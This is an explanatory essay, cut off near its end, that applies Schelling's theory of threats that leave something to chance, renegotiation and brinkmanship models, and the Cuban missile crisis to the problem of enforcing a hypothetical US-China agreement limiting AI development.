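# Threats that leave something to chance as a way to enforce limits on AI development

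## Why a threat to punish cheating on AI limits is hard to believe

In an AI restraint agreement, rival states would each limit the development of more capable AI on condition that the others do too. No such agreement exists. Great powers have no court or police force above them, so they would have to enforce the deal themselves. The most readily available punishment for cheating is to drop the limits and start racing again, but that would also hurt the punisher, which makes the threat hard to believe. Nuclear strategists faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when the United States threatened to answer limited attacks with a war that could destroy its own cities. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested threatening instead to create a risk of shared disaster, with the final outcome partly outside the threatener's control. How much that idea could add to an AI agreement depends on how badly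 the threat to resume racing fails.

### Where US-China diplomacy stands

The United States and China are the most likely parties to an AI restraint agreement. So far they have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two governments would exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, hold their next exchange by November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but judged that the summit had produced "no major breakthroughs".

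On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which covered his remarks, also reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). A day later, Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That rule covers how armed forces use AI but does not limit how capable the systems may become. Bessent also said that competition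 would continue and that American labs needed to keep their lead (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026).

As of early December 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted a binding limit on AI development. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) describes their dialogue as coming "without a commitment to slow AI development". Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The discussion of enforcement below concerns an agreement that nobody has negotiated yet.

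### What each side would promise, and how it might cheat

Suppose two states did reach such an agreement. They might cap the computing power used in any one training run (the process in which a model learns from data), the number of advanced chips each side operates, or the use of AI systems to design their successors. Whatever the rule, each state agrees to slow down in exchange for the other doing the same. Both must think this is worthwhile, presumably because they expect a race to leave too little time for testing and to push dangerous systems into use. But each would still do better, or believe it would, if it secretly carried on while the other slowed down.

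A cheat could build a secret data centre, but other methods would be harder to detect. It could split a forbidden training run into pieces that each fall under the cap, report a large run as routine work for customers, or rent computing power in a third country. The US Commerce Department's new chip restrictions of November 2026 already extend to overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent capacity, AsiaOne reports. Better algorithms would be harder still to detect, since a small team that finds a more efficient training method can get more out of permitted hardware without new buildings that satellites could photograph.

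In practice, the evidence of cheating would often be partial. We can set that aside for now and assume the victim is certain of the breach. If the threat to punish is weak even under that assumption, doubt about the breach can only weaken it further.

The victim of cheating would first think of resuming development, partly because it could do so without anyone's help. It would still have its laboratories, chips and engineers, all working below capacity. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a material breach of a two-party treaty also entitles the other party to end or suspend it. Resuming development fits the offence as well, because it denies the cheat what it wanted, which was for its rival to stand still. The victim could instead use milder sanctions such as trade pressure, but any deal of the form "we will limit ourselves if you do" already implies a threat to return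 to racing.

### Deterrence, compellence and credibility

Deterrence uses a threat to keep someone from doing something, as in "If you exceed the cap, we will race." Compellence, a word Schelling coined in *Arms and Influence* (1966), uses a threat to make someone do something or stop what they have already begun, as in "Shut down that data centre by June or we will race."

Schelling thought it harder to compel a state than to deter it. A state that wants to deter can announce its threat and wait, but one that wants to compel has to set a deadline and keep up the pressure until the other side moves. The other side then has to give way in public, whereas a government that has been deterred can say it never meant to exceed the limits. When a state breaks limits on AI, the victim usually finds out afterward, when deterrence has already failed. Compellence can then recover only part of what the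 victim has lost. The cheat can switch off its machines, but its engineers will remember what they learned, and the trained model fits on a few storage drives.

Both kinds of threat work only if they are credible, meaning that the other side believes the threatener would carry them out if ignored. A severe threat is not necessarily credible. When a parent threatens to cancel a family holiday over an unmade bed, the child doesn't believe it and leaves the bed unmade, because the child knows how much the parent wants the holiday.

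### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. One state, the tempted state, decides whether to cheat. If it cheats, the other state, the victim, finds out and decides whether to leave the breach unpunished or resume the race.

| What happens | Tempted state gets | Victim gets |
|---|---|---|
| The tempted state complies and the limits hold | 0 | 1 |
| The tempted state cheats and the victim lets it pass | 1 | 0 |
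| The tempted state cheats and the race resumes | −9 | −20 |

Each column has its own unit, which is the amount that state gains by getting its way. The tempted state gains 1 − 0 = 1 by cheating unpunished instead of complying. The victim also gains 1 if the limits hold and it doesn't have to tolerate a breach. X and Y are the losses from a renewed race on these two scales, so X = 9 and Y = 20.

If Y is 20 and X is 9, the victim of a breach loses 20 times what it had at stake in the breach when a race follows, and the cheat loses 9 times what it hoped to gain. The two scales cannot be compared with each other, so these figures do not mean that the victim suffers about twice as much as the cheat. Y is larger because months of hidden work give the cheat a head start, and the victim faces the same dangers with a poorer chance of winning.

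Working backward from the victim's choice after a breach shows what will happen. The victim gets 0 if it lets the breach pass and −20 if it resumes the race, so it lets the breach pass. The tempted state can predict this, so it expects to get 1 from cheating and 0 from complying, and it cheats. The victim ends up with 0, however firmly it promised to retaliate.

If the tempted state had believed the threat, it would have compared −9 with 0 and complied. The victim would have received its payoff of 1 and lost nothing by making the threat, since it would not have had to carry it out. This is why a government would want to make such a threat beforehand, but would want to be free of it if the other state cheated anyway.

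The plans "comply" and "race if they cheat" form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own plan alone. But they form an equilibrium only because the victim never has to act on its plan. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires a plan to be the best one available at every point the players could reach, even points they don't expect to reach. The victim's plan fails this test because racing is not its best option once the other side has cheated.

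Whether the threat is believable depends on whether the victim prefers an unpunished breach to a race, and very little on the exact numbers. Raising the cheat's loss in a race from 9 to 900 would not deter a cheat that expects no race. If the race became worse for the victim too, the threat would be more frightening but less believable. A government that saw its rival's lead as a prelude to subjugation might prefer the race. It would then race without hesitation, and its threat would be believable without leaving anything to chance. The problem arises for states that fear the race more than falling somewhat behind, and these states also have the most reason to sign an AI restraint agreement.

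### The renegotiation problem

The example gives each side one move, but real rivals deal with each other for decades. This repetition seems at first to make the threat credible. Suppose both states follow the rule "comply as long as nobody has cheated; after any breach, race for good". Once a race is under way, each expects the other to keep racing, and holding back while a rival races is plausibly worse than racing too. Neither side would then stop on its own, so the threat passes Selten's test.

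The threat passes the test because the test considers one state at a time, but two governments can also talk. After the breach, either could propose that the cheat stop, that the victim overlook the breach, and that both go back to the limits. This would spare the victim a loss of 20 and the cheat a loss of 9. The renegotiation problem is that both gain by cancelling the punishment, so the cheat does not expect it and the threat cannot deter cheating.

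Two papers from 1989 made this idea precise. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin compared the futures that an agreement prescribes after each possible history of compliance and breach. They called the agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if none of these futures is better for every player than another. The rule "race for good" fails this test because it prescribes compliance after good behaviour, worth 0 and 1 in the example, and the race after a breach, worth −9 and −20. Both players prefer compliance, and they already trusted it enough to begin there, so it is the obvious course to return to. In *Collective Dynamic Consistency in Repeated Games*, B. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray required that an equilibrium never prescribe a course that the players would jointly want to renegotiate, counting only alternatives that are themselves safe from later renegotiation.

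That proviso raises the fair objection that a victim who forgives one breach has little reason to trust the repaired agreement. The cheat has learned that cheating works and will presumably do it again. This lowers the value of forgiveness, but perhaps not by enough to make punishment the better choice. Suppose, to extend the invented numbers, that every further breach leaves the victim worse off by another 1. The victim could then overlook 20 more breaches before it was as badly off as in the race. Each time, it would be choosing between one more small loss and a very large one, so a patient cheat could get what it wanted through a series of small breaches.

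Some punishments survive renegotiation. Farrell and Maskin showed that patient players can sustain cooperation if the punishment hurts the cheat but leaves the victim no worse off than before the breach, because the victim then has no reason to call it off. For instance, the cheat might halt its own AI development for a year while the victim continues. It would accept this only because refusing would prolong the halt and because it valued future cooperation. AI may weaken the second reason, since a state that believes its hidden project will soon give it a decisive lead has little reason to value future cooperation.

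The US-China incident channel should help the two governments clear up a misunderstanding before either reacts to it. But it would also make it easier to settle after a real breach, and a side planning to cheat could count on that in advance, which could make the threat less credible.

A victim might still punish a breach. It might want a reputation for keeping its word. But in the example, that reputation would have to be worth more than 20 times what the victim lost in the breach, and a state with only one serious rival in AI has few other uses for it. Its leaders might also be furious, or afraid of looking weak at home. A state considering cheating therefore can't be certain that the victim will hold back.

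## How a chance of disaster makes a threat believable

Doubt about whether the victim will punish a breach does little, by itself, to deter one. Suppose the victim in the running example announces that it may resume the race if its rival exceeds the cap. The rival can work out that, when the time comes, the victim will still prefer to let the breach pass. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling held that a threatener should generally say that it will act. A threatener that says "I may act" admits that it can still choose not to, and a victim that then overlooks the breach confirms that this is what it chooses.

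In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling took the national border as a rough dividing line between threats that are easy to believe and threats that are not. Other states readily believe that a country will defend its homeland, but it has to work to convince them that it will fight over anything abroad. A threat to race because of a data centre in another country is therefore harder to make believable.

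Schelling did find one kind of "may" that can work, in which the threatener means "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." If the threat is only "I may act if I choose", the rival can often guess what the threatener will want. But if the outcome depends on events that neither government fully controls, the rival could not be sure of it even if it knew the threatener's wishes perfectly. Schelling thought the popular advice to "keep the enemy guessing" made sense only if the enemy was guessing about events rather than motives.

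This idea grew largely out of the problem of defending West Berlin, a city deep inside East Germany that Western troops could not have held. Joshua Pollack, in the first half of Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), writes that American strategists who discussed deterrence around 1960 were concerned with little else. The United States could hardly threaten to start a nuclear war over Berlin deliberately, since doing so might be national suicide. It could more plausibly warn that fighting there might lead to a nuclear war that nobody had decided on. Pollack therefore treats the possible loss of control as what makes the threat work.

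### Where the chance comes from

The uncertainty has to come from something the threatener doesn't control. Schelling's possible causes of an unintended nuclear war included mechanical failures, false alarms, somebody's panic or mischief, the influence of third parties, and a government's mistaken belief about what its enemy intends.

Schelling emphasized how governments ordinarily make decisions. A quick decision in a crisis can depend on who is in the room, whether the staff have finished a particular study, and how forcefully one adviser argues. A president may have delegated part of the decision to someone who will decide differently. Secrecy limits how far officials can prepare, and they may be unable to plan openly for steps that would break the law. He argued that no government therefore has a firm plan for every important contingency, and that a government cannot predict exactly how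 it will respond, let alone promise that response to someone else.

These weaknesses deter a rival only if its own misconduct makes them more dangerous. If the Soviet Union pressed a neighbour, American forces would go on alert, when a false alarm is more likely to end in war. Soviet leaders could see that pressing the neighbour raised the risk and that stopping lowered it. The Americans did not have to announce this threat or even know they were making it, because they would have gone on alert anyway to protect themselves.

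For this kind of threat to enforce an AI restraint agreement, a breach would have to raise the chance of a return to racing, or of a clash over sabotage, in a way that the wronged state's leaders could not simply stop. For instance, laboratories might begin preparing to race as soon as rumours of a breach spread, or a security ministry might act before the cabinet had met. No such agreement exists, so nobody can observe how likely this is.

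Unintended wars may also be rarer than Schelling supposed. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, finds little historical evidence that accidents or inadvertent escalation have been primary causes of modern wars. Strategists of Schelling's generation relied heavily on the example of July 1914, which they saw as a slide into war driven by mobilisation timetables. Most historians now see a deliberate political process. If they are right, the chance that a crisis escalates to war without anyone choosing it may be small, though there have been too few grave crises between nuclear states to estimate it. Deterrence depends on the risk a rival perceives, and a rival that accepts the historians' account might perceive little.

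The essay also points out a tension in Schelling's own work. In *Strategy and Arms Control*, written with Morton Halperin, he wanted to make accidental war less likely, but in his writing on threats from about the same time, he wanted to exploit the danger of it. An AI restraint agreement would face the same tension. Good inspections and a channel for explaining incidents would prevent needless races, but they would also remove some of the chance that this kind of threat depends on.

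### The boat, the slope and the trip wires

Two people sit in a rowing boat. One says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," and the other doesn't believe it. If the first starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other will take the threat more seriously, because the first only has to decide to keep rocking, not to drown anybody.

Talk alone cannot make such a threat believable, because the danger must be real. A government cannot just announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that makes everyone a little less sure of keeping events under control, such as bringing in a new kind of weapon or a headstrong ally.

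Schelling used the same idea to give "brinkmanship" a clearer meaning. According to Pollack's Arms Control Wonk essay, the word came from Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic presidential candidate, who used it in February 1956 to attack Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. Dulles had told *Life* magazine that he and President Eisenhower had walked to the brink of war three times and looked it in the face. That brink sounds like the edge of a cliff, where a person with steady nerves can stand safely and decide whether to jump.

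Schelling describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the chasm. Anyone standing on it may slip despite their best efforts and drag down a companion roped to them, and neither can tell exactly how much more dangerous the next few steps will be. Brinkmanship means stepping onto that slope on purpose, in view of the opponent. The same threat would frighten nobody on a cliff with a firm edge, where a person would fall only by jumping, because the companion would know that they did not mean to jump.

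The practical case was American troops in Western Europe, who were usually explained as a trip wire because an attack on them would bring the United States into the war whether it wanted to fight or not. A trip wire either works or doesn't, but Schelling pictured a series of wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of an explosion rising as the attacker moved from one to the next. In a 1962 article that Arms Control Wonk summarises, he argued that nuclear weapons stationed in Europe mattered less for winning a land war than for the danger that a local nuclear exchange would grow into a strategic one.

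The risk of general war gives a limited response a purpose even where it would probably lose. Threatening only a risk also leaves the government making the threat a way out if the attacker cannot stop, perhaps because an ally it doesn't control is doing the fighting. A government that has promised certain war must then start one or lose its credibility. If it has threatened a 5% chance of war, it can take that risk and still have a 95% chance of avoiding general war.

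In *Tripped Up About Tripwires* (2021), a War on the Rocks discussion with Doyle Hodges, the political scientists Paul Poast and Dan Reiter doubt that small garrisons deter anyone and argue that Schelling was wrong about this. Their objection most weakens the case for an all-or-nothing tripwire. A graduated series of tripwires could withstand it, but only if an attack on the garrison led to further steps, such as alerts and reinforcements, that were dangerous in themselves.

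A further step that one government means as a small addition to the risk may look much larger to the government that has to answer it. In a memo that President Kennedy read in July 1961, Schelling proposed that any nuclear weapons used over Berlin should serve to signal risk rather than to destroy targets. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* quotes the reply of Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official, that if one side used three weapons, the other might use six and the first would answer with twelve, until somebody decided that the point was to gain the advantage of a first strike.

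### How large the chance must be

Schelling's algebra for the fractional threat uses the same payoffs as the running example, with X and Y left as letters. Let π stand for the probability that a breach brings the disaster (the letter has nothing to do with circles here). A state that complies gets 0. A state that cheats gains 1 with probability 1 − π and loses X with probability π, so on average it can expect:

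(1 − π) × 1 − π × X = 1 − π(1 + X)

Cheating is worse than complying when this figure is below 0, which happens when:

π > 1/(1 + X)

With X = 9, the floor is 10%. If a breach carries a 5% chance of a race, the tempted state expects to gain 0.5 by cheating, so it cheats. If the chance is 15%, it expects to lose 0.5, so it complies. The worse a race would be for the cheating state, the smaller the chance needs to be. Raising X from 9 to 900 lowers the floor from 10% to about 0.1%, whereas the same increase made no difference when nobody believed the threat.

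The argument so far doesn't explain why the victim should stop at 10% or 15%. Schelling noticed that a promise has to be kept when it succeeds, so promising too much is wasteful, whereas a threat has to be carried out when it fails. Somebody who threatens to set off a grenade in a room where tear gas would have been frightening enough loses nothing by the excess, provided the others comply. If threats never failed, an excessive one would be unnecessary but harmless.

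### When the threat fails anyway

Threats sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to their size. The state making the threat may have misjudged its rival, which might be one of the few that would rather race than comply. The rival may not have understood the threat, or may have committed to the forbidden project before hearing of it. It may also be unable to comply. For example, a company might exceed the cap in an AI restraint agreement without its government's knowledge, in which case no threat to that government could have prevented the breach.

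Call the probability of all such failures P, and suppose for now that it does not depend on π. When a sufficiently large threat works, the victim gets 1. When it fails, the victim faces a chance π of losing Y. On average it can expect:

(1 − P) × 1 − P × πY = 1 − P − PπY

Making no threat gives the victim 0, because the tempted state then cheats and the victim lets the breach pass. A threat is therefore worth making only if:

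π < (1 − P)/(PY)

With P = 0.2 and Y = 20, the ceiling is 0.8/4, or 20%. The table covers several sizes of threat, using the running example's invented numbers.

| Chance that a breach brings a race | Does a rival that weighs the odds comply? | What the victim can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no threat) | No | 0 |
| 5% | No | −1 |
| Just over 10% | Yes | About 0.4 |
| 15% | Yes | 0.2 |
| 20% | Yes | 0 |
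| 100% | Yes | −3.2 |

The best threat carries a chance of a race just above the floor, which is the lowest chance that deters. A 5% threat is worse than none, because it fails to deter and the victim still runs the risk. Threatening a certain race deters every rival that can be deterred, but one time in five the threat fails and the victim suffers the full loss of 20. With these payoffs, threatening a certain race is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 5%, while a threat just above the floor is worthwhile up to a third. Beyond that, the ceiling, which is the highest chance of a race worth threatening, is below the floor, so no threat of a race is worth making.

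Keeping P fixed is a strong assumption, as Schelling acknowledged. It divides burglars into those who steal for money, whom a high enough chance of prison will deter, and those who steal for fun, whom no available threat will deter. Real burglars differ by degree, and so would governments. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival has an X of 9, a 20% chance that X is only 4, and a 10% chance that nothing will deter it. An X of 4 puts the floor at 20%. A threat just above 10% is now worth about 0.1 to the victim, while one just above 20% is worth about 0.5, because it deters the tougher rival as well. Threatening a certain race would still be a mistake, at −1.1. Uncertainty about the rival can therefore justify a threat above the minimum but below the maximum.

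Schelling also showed that the algebra is the same if π is read as a fraction of a fine or prison sentence. A 15% chance of losing 20 equals, on average, a certain loss of 3. Chance lets a state scale down a huge threat, which helps if it has nothing smaller to threaten. In this calculation, a smaller, certain penalty could do the same job.

A real government would not know its π to within ten percentage points. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) describes the same two limits in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles. The risk of war had to be high enough for the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to comply and low enough for President Kennedy to tolerate. On the day the blockade began, Kennedy put the chance of war at 20%. Daniel Ellsberg, a young analyst in one of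 the working groups, and his immediate superiors put it between 0.1% and 1%. Ellsberg later decided that the higher estimates of more senior officials had been right, and that his own had been too low because he had not known how far the leaders were losing control.

The floor applies to the risk the cheat perceives, since that determines whether it is deterred, while the ceiling applies to the actual risk, which the victim has to bear. A danger known only to the victim's own officials therefore exposes the victim to harm without deterring the cheat.

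### Why the victim must not hold the dice

Threatening a 10% chance of a race, rather than a certain one, does not make the victim want to punish. If it can still choose after the breach, it will do nothing, because doing nothing is worth 0 and running the risk is worth −2 (10% of −20). The smaller loss helps a little, since a government that valued its reputation at 3 would follow through at a loss of 2 but not at a loss of 20. But any smaller punishment would have the same advantage.

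Suppose the victim had promised to draw one ball from a bag of ten after any breach and to resume the race if the ball was black. After a breach, it could refuse to draw. If it drew a black ball, it could still decide not to resume the race, and the cheat would gladly agree. The renegotiation problem arises at both points, so a cheat that foresees this has no reason to fear the threat.

If the breach itself triggers the risk, the victim has nothing left to decide, and chance determines what happens next. At a 15% risk, the cheat expects to lose 0.5 however forgiving the victim is. The two governments can still talk, and if no race has started, they can return to the limits. Reconciling does not weaken the threat, because the cheat has already run the risk. Dixit and colleagues write that the threatener must arrange beforehand to lose control over whether the disaster happens while keeping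 control of its probability.

The danger must be beyond the control of both the victim and the cheat, even if they cooperate. If a telephone call between the two leaders could remove it, the cheat would plan on making the call. The disaster must also be hard to undo once it has begun. A nuclear war meets that condition more clearly than an AI race, which two governments might agree to stop after a few bad weeks.

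Some theorists reject this role for chance and insist that people make every decision in a conflict, as Pollack notes in Arms Control Wonk. But Schelling's idea of chance includes the actions of people whom leaders don't fully control. To a president, a general who exceeds orders is as much an outside event as a faulty radar. Whether the threat is believable therefore depends on whether leaders who would like to forgive a breach can count on stopping everyone else from responding to it.

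### What surviving one crisis proves

If a threat leaves something to chance, a state that cheats and suffers nothing has little reason to conclude that the threat was empty. A breach with a 10% chance of causing a race will pass without one nine times out of ten. Schelling compared drawing that conclusion to playing Russian roulette once and deciding that it isn't dangerous. The conclusion would be reasonable if the victim of the breach had threatened to punish it deliberately, because the victim would then have chosen to do nothing.

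Getting through one crisis unharmed is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a government thinks a certain kind of crisis is equally likely to carry a 2% or a 20% risk of disaster, and it then gets through one unharmed. This would happen 98% of the time at the lower risk and 80% of the time at the higher one, so the probability of the higher risk falls only from 50% to about 45%. After ten such crises without disaster, it would be down to about 12%.

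Chance also makes a long series of small breaches more dangerous for the cheat. If every breach carried the full 10% risk of starting a race, twenty breaches would carry a risk of about 88%. Small breaches would presumably carry smaller risks, but these would still add up.

The risks of repeated threats add up for the victim too. Pollack's greatest worry about such threats is that if states keep the risk of nuclear war above zero because they find it useful, nuclear weapons will almost inevitably be used again sooner or later. The same reasoning would apply to an AI restraint agreement that depended on repeatedly coming close to collapse.

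### Compelling a state that has already cheated

Schelling's view that compelling is harder than deterring also holds for threats of shared risk, because the side that compels has to move first. If I park my car across your road, I can just sit still. To make me move, you have to drive at me, so the decision to collide is yours.

A threat meant to force the other side to act often requires inflicting the punishment until they give in. Nobody can do this with certain disaster, because nothing would be left to save by the time the other side gave in. But a government might be willing to start a moderate risk of disaster. Schelling suggested that a 1% chance of disaster for every week of defiance is roughly like losing 1% of what the disaster would destroy each week. Over a year, the chance of disaster would reach about 41%. The growing danger also partly serves as a deadline. Without a deadline,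 as Dixit and colleagues observe, the other side can simply stall.

Compelling a cheat to give way exposes the victim to risk sooner than deterring cheating does. With a deterrent threat just above the floor, the victim in the example accepts a 10% chance of a race only in the one case in five where the threat fails, so its expected loss is 0.4. To compel, it has to start the risk at once, whatever its rival is like. If the rival gives way only after the full 10% risk has run, the victim has borne an expected loss of 2 to recover something worth at most 1.

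Backing down must also end the danger quickly, or the cheat gains nothing. Khrushchev announced on October 28, 1962 that he would withdraw the missiles, but construction at the sites continued for a few days and the two governments did not settle the terms until November 20. The American military chiefs still wanted to attack during this time. Dixit and colleagues note that the Soviets would have had no reason to back down if they had feared that Kennedy could not restrain his chiefs. A state that switched off a forbidden data centre would likewise want to know that the victim could stop whatever the breach had started. But the more easily the victim could stop it, the less reason the state would have had to fear the risk.

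The cheat can also hold out, hoping the victim will give in first. Schelling thought that even this might improve the victim's position. Previously the cheat won if neither side did anything, but now both are in danger while they wait, and the outcome depends on how much risk each will bear before giving in.

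## Who backs down, and whether leaders really lose control

If neither side gives in at once, the crisis becomes a contest of endurance. Each government can give way now, or hold on longer at a somewhat higher risk and hope that the other gives way first. The political scientist Robert Powell modelled this contest in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003). Neither government has to be reckless to hold on, because both may hate every increase in the risk but hate giving way more.

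### How much risk each side will run

A state's resolve is the highest risk of disaster it will run in order to prevail rather than give way. Suppose it could be sure of prevailing if it first ran a risk r of disaster. It would then get the value of prevailing with probability 1 − r and the value of disaster with probability r. It should accept as long as the average is at least as good as yielding, so the largest acceptable r is:

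resolve = (value of prevailing − value of yielding) / (value of prevailing − value of disaster)

The numerator is what the state has at stake in the dispute, and the denominator is the difference in value to the state between victory and disaster. Daniel Ellsberg used the same quantity in his 1959 lectures on blackmail and called it the "critical risk". Powell derives it and calls it "resolve".

In the running example, the cheat prevails if it keeps its forbidden project and yields if it returns to the limits. The victim prevails if the cheat returns to the limits and yields if it lets the breach pass. The invented payoffs give these figures:

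| | Prevailing | Yielding | Renewed race | Resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat | 1 | 0 | −9 | 1/10 = 10% |
| Victim | 1 | 0 | −20 | 1/21, or about 4.8% |

The two states' payoffs are in different units, but the units cancel in the formula, so we can compare the states' resolve. Since each side stands to gain 1 by getting its way, the victim is more resolute only if its Y is smaller than the cheat's X.

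### Why the victim would lose a contest after the breach

Suppose the breach has happened and every week of deadlock carries a 1% chance of a race. The total risk passes 4.8% in the fifth week, which is more than the victim will bear. The cheat could hold out for ten weeks. If both know this, the victim gives way at once, because waiting even a day would mean running a risk in a contest it was going to lose.

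Powell draws the same conclusion for nuclear crises in general. When both sides know which of them is more resolute, the less resolute side never escalates, so there is no crisis. Under an AI restraint agreement, breaches might therefore pass without confrontation, and outsiders might mistake the calm for compliance.

This reasoning assumes that each state sets its limit at the start and keeps to it. A government that had survived four weeks might instead regard that danger as past and carry on. But its rival might do the same, so this wouldn't obviously help the victim.

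Powell argues that crises happen because governments are often unsure who is more resolute. If each thinks it is probably the more resolute one, each may escalate, expecting the other to back down. As the weeks pass and neither does, both learn that they have underestimated their opponent, until one decides that the risk is too high and its chances of winning are too low.

Powell compares the contest to an auction in which the loser pays as well as the winner. In brinkmanship, both sides bear the risk that has built up by the time the loser drops out. A state that expects to lose should therefore not bid, and a state that is unsure should bid cautiously. In one of Powell's illustrations, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve, meaning the greatest risk it would accept for guaranteed success, is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only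 about 1.5%, because holding on longer would make success only somewhat more likely, which isn't worth the extra danger.

Uncertainty therefore gives the victim a little hope. If both governments were equally unsure of each other, both would bid cautiously, and the victim would still tend to drop out first. It would do better if the cheat overestimated how tough it was. Making each week more dangerous would not help. As Powell reports, the economist Barry Nalebuff showed in 1986 that states in this kind of model drop out sooner when risk rises faster, so the total risk they run stays the same.

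The victim could also try to make a race less harmful to itself, for instance by keeping its laboratories ready to resume work. If that cut its loss from 20 to 5, its resolve would rise to 1/6, or about 17%, and it could outlast the cheat. Powell studied the nuclear equivalent, a national missile defence for the United States, and concluded that it would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons striking the country unless it were extremely effective. With less to lose, American leaders would press harder in a crisis, even if they were not overconfident.

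### Why the risk has to be in place beforehand

Deterring the cheat requires a risk of disaster just over 10%, but the victim will not create that much risk after the breach. Even if the victim were certain to prevail unless disaster struck, its expected payoff at a 10% risk would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, which is worse than the 0 it gets by letting the breach pass.

The same government would have accepted the same risk a year earlier. Before the breach, when it expected to face the danger only if the threat failed, it would have accepted a risk of up to 20%. Afterward it will accept no more than 4.8%. Every risk large enough to deter and small enough to be worth threatening falls between those two figures.

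The result therefore depends on whether the breach itself sets off the risk. If it does, the victim's resolve no longer matters. But if the victim has to raise the risk step by step after the breach, it will stop too early, and the cheat can count on that. Devices that take away the victim's choice could solve this problem, but they create other dangers.

Without such a device, the threat relies on leaders losing control of events in a crisis. Scholars have studied the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 more closely than any other case for signs that this can happen.

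### What happened over Cuba

The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined the crisis in *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis* (1985), and Powell quotes his three main findings about risk. Leading officials believed that nuclear war could come without either side making a calculated decision to start one. They were willing to accept some risk of this, and they consciously manipulated the risk to influence what the Soviet Union could do.

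This looks like a description of brinkmanship, but Trachtenberg hesitated to call it that. He thought the theory required statesmen who were eager to outdo each other in raising the risk, and he had found no such eagerness. Powell replies that the theory doesn't require it, and instead predicts leaders who are very reluctant to raise the risk but even more reluctant to back down.

Trachtenberg also concluded that the balance of nuclear forces mattered in 1962. The formula for resolve suggests one reason it could, since a side that expects to suffer less in a war can tolerate a higher risk of one. But superiority was evidently not the only thing that mattered. Katzenstein (2025) points out in *The Missiles of 1962* that the United States had about seventeen times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, a lead that should have stopped Khrushchev from sending missiles to Cuba and made Kennedy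 bolder about attacking them.

The findings about risk concern what officials believed. The actual danger is harder to establish, but some events did escape the leaders' control. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott's *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) describes several. A confused American pilot flew a U-2 spy plane into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters that went up to meet him carried nuclear-tipped missiles because of standard alert procedures. Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. The warning radars that the Americans had hastily set up facing south were prone to false alarms.

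Meanwhile, more than 100,000 American combat troops gathered in south Florida for a possible invasion. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* reports that conferences of participants, held from the late 1980s onward, revealed that Soviet tactical nuclear weapons had been in Cuba. An invasion would therefore have been more dangerous than its planners knew.

None of these incidents led to war, partly because people intervened. Katzenstein credits base commanders and submarine captains with halting escalations that organisational or technical failures had begun. Delegation is usually a reason to expect accidents, but in 1962 the people on the spot were also a safeguard.

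Katzenstein argues that fear of an inadvertent war pushed both leaders toward a settlement. In return for the withdrawal of the Soviet missiles, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately committed the United States to removing its missiles from Turkey. Such a concession lowers the other side's resolve by making yielding less bad for it. If the victim in the running example could make yielding worth 0.5 to the cheat, the cheat's resolve would fall from 10% to 5%. But a state that expected a reward for stopping would have a new reason to cheat.

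Katzenstein writes that during the Cuban missile crisis Schelling felt exuberant at the prospect of Khrushchev's humiliation and could not understand the anxiety around Kennedy. Shortly afterward Stanley Kubrick, who was planning the film that became *Dr. Strangelove*, asked Schelling for a plausible way a nuclear war might begin, and Schelling said he couldn't think of one. In Katzenstein's reading, Schelling believed that nuclear wars result from decisions rather than accidents. That belief is hard to reconcile with his theory, in which the danger comes from events that nobody decides.

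### Somebody still has to choose

Pauly and McDermott turn this difficulty into a general objection. A radar may fail or a pilot may stray, but a leader still decides what to do about it. Even the accidental use of a nuclear weapon, they argue, would not lead to nuclear war unless the other side answered with its own. Apart from a true doomsday machine, which nobody is known to have built in full, nuclear war always requires a decision by someone who could refuse. If that person is as rational as Schelling's theory supposes, they will refuse. The opponent can work this out, so the risk of an accident adds nothing to the threat.

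They therefore replace Schelling's slope with a cliff that has ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge, perhaps injured, and can decide whether to climb back up.

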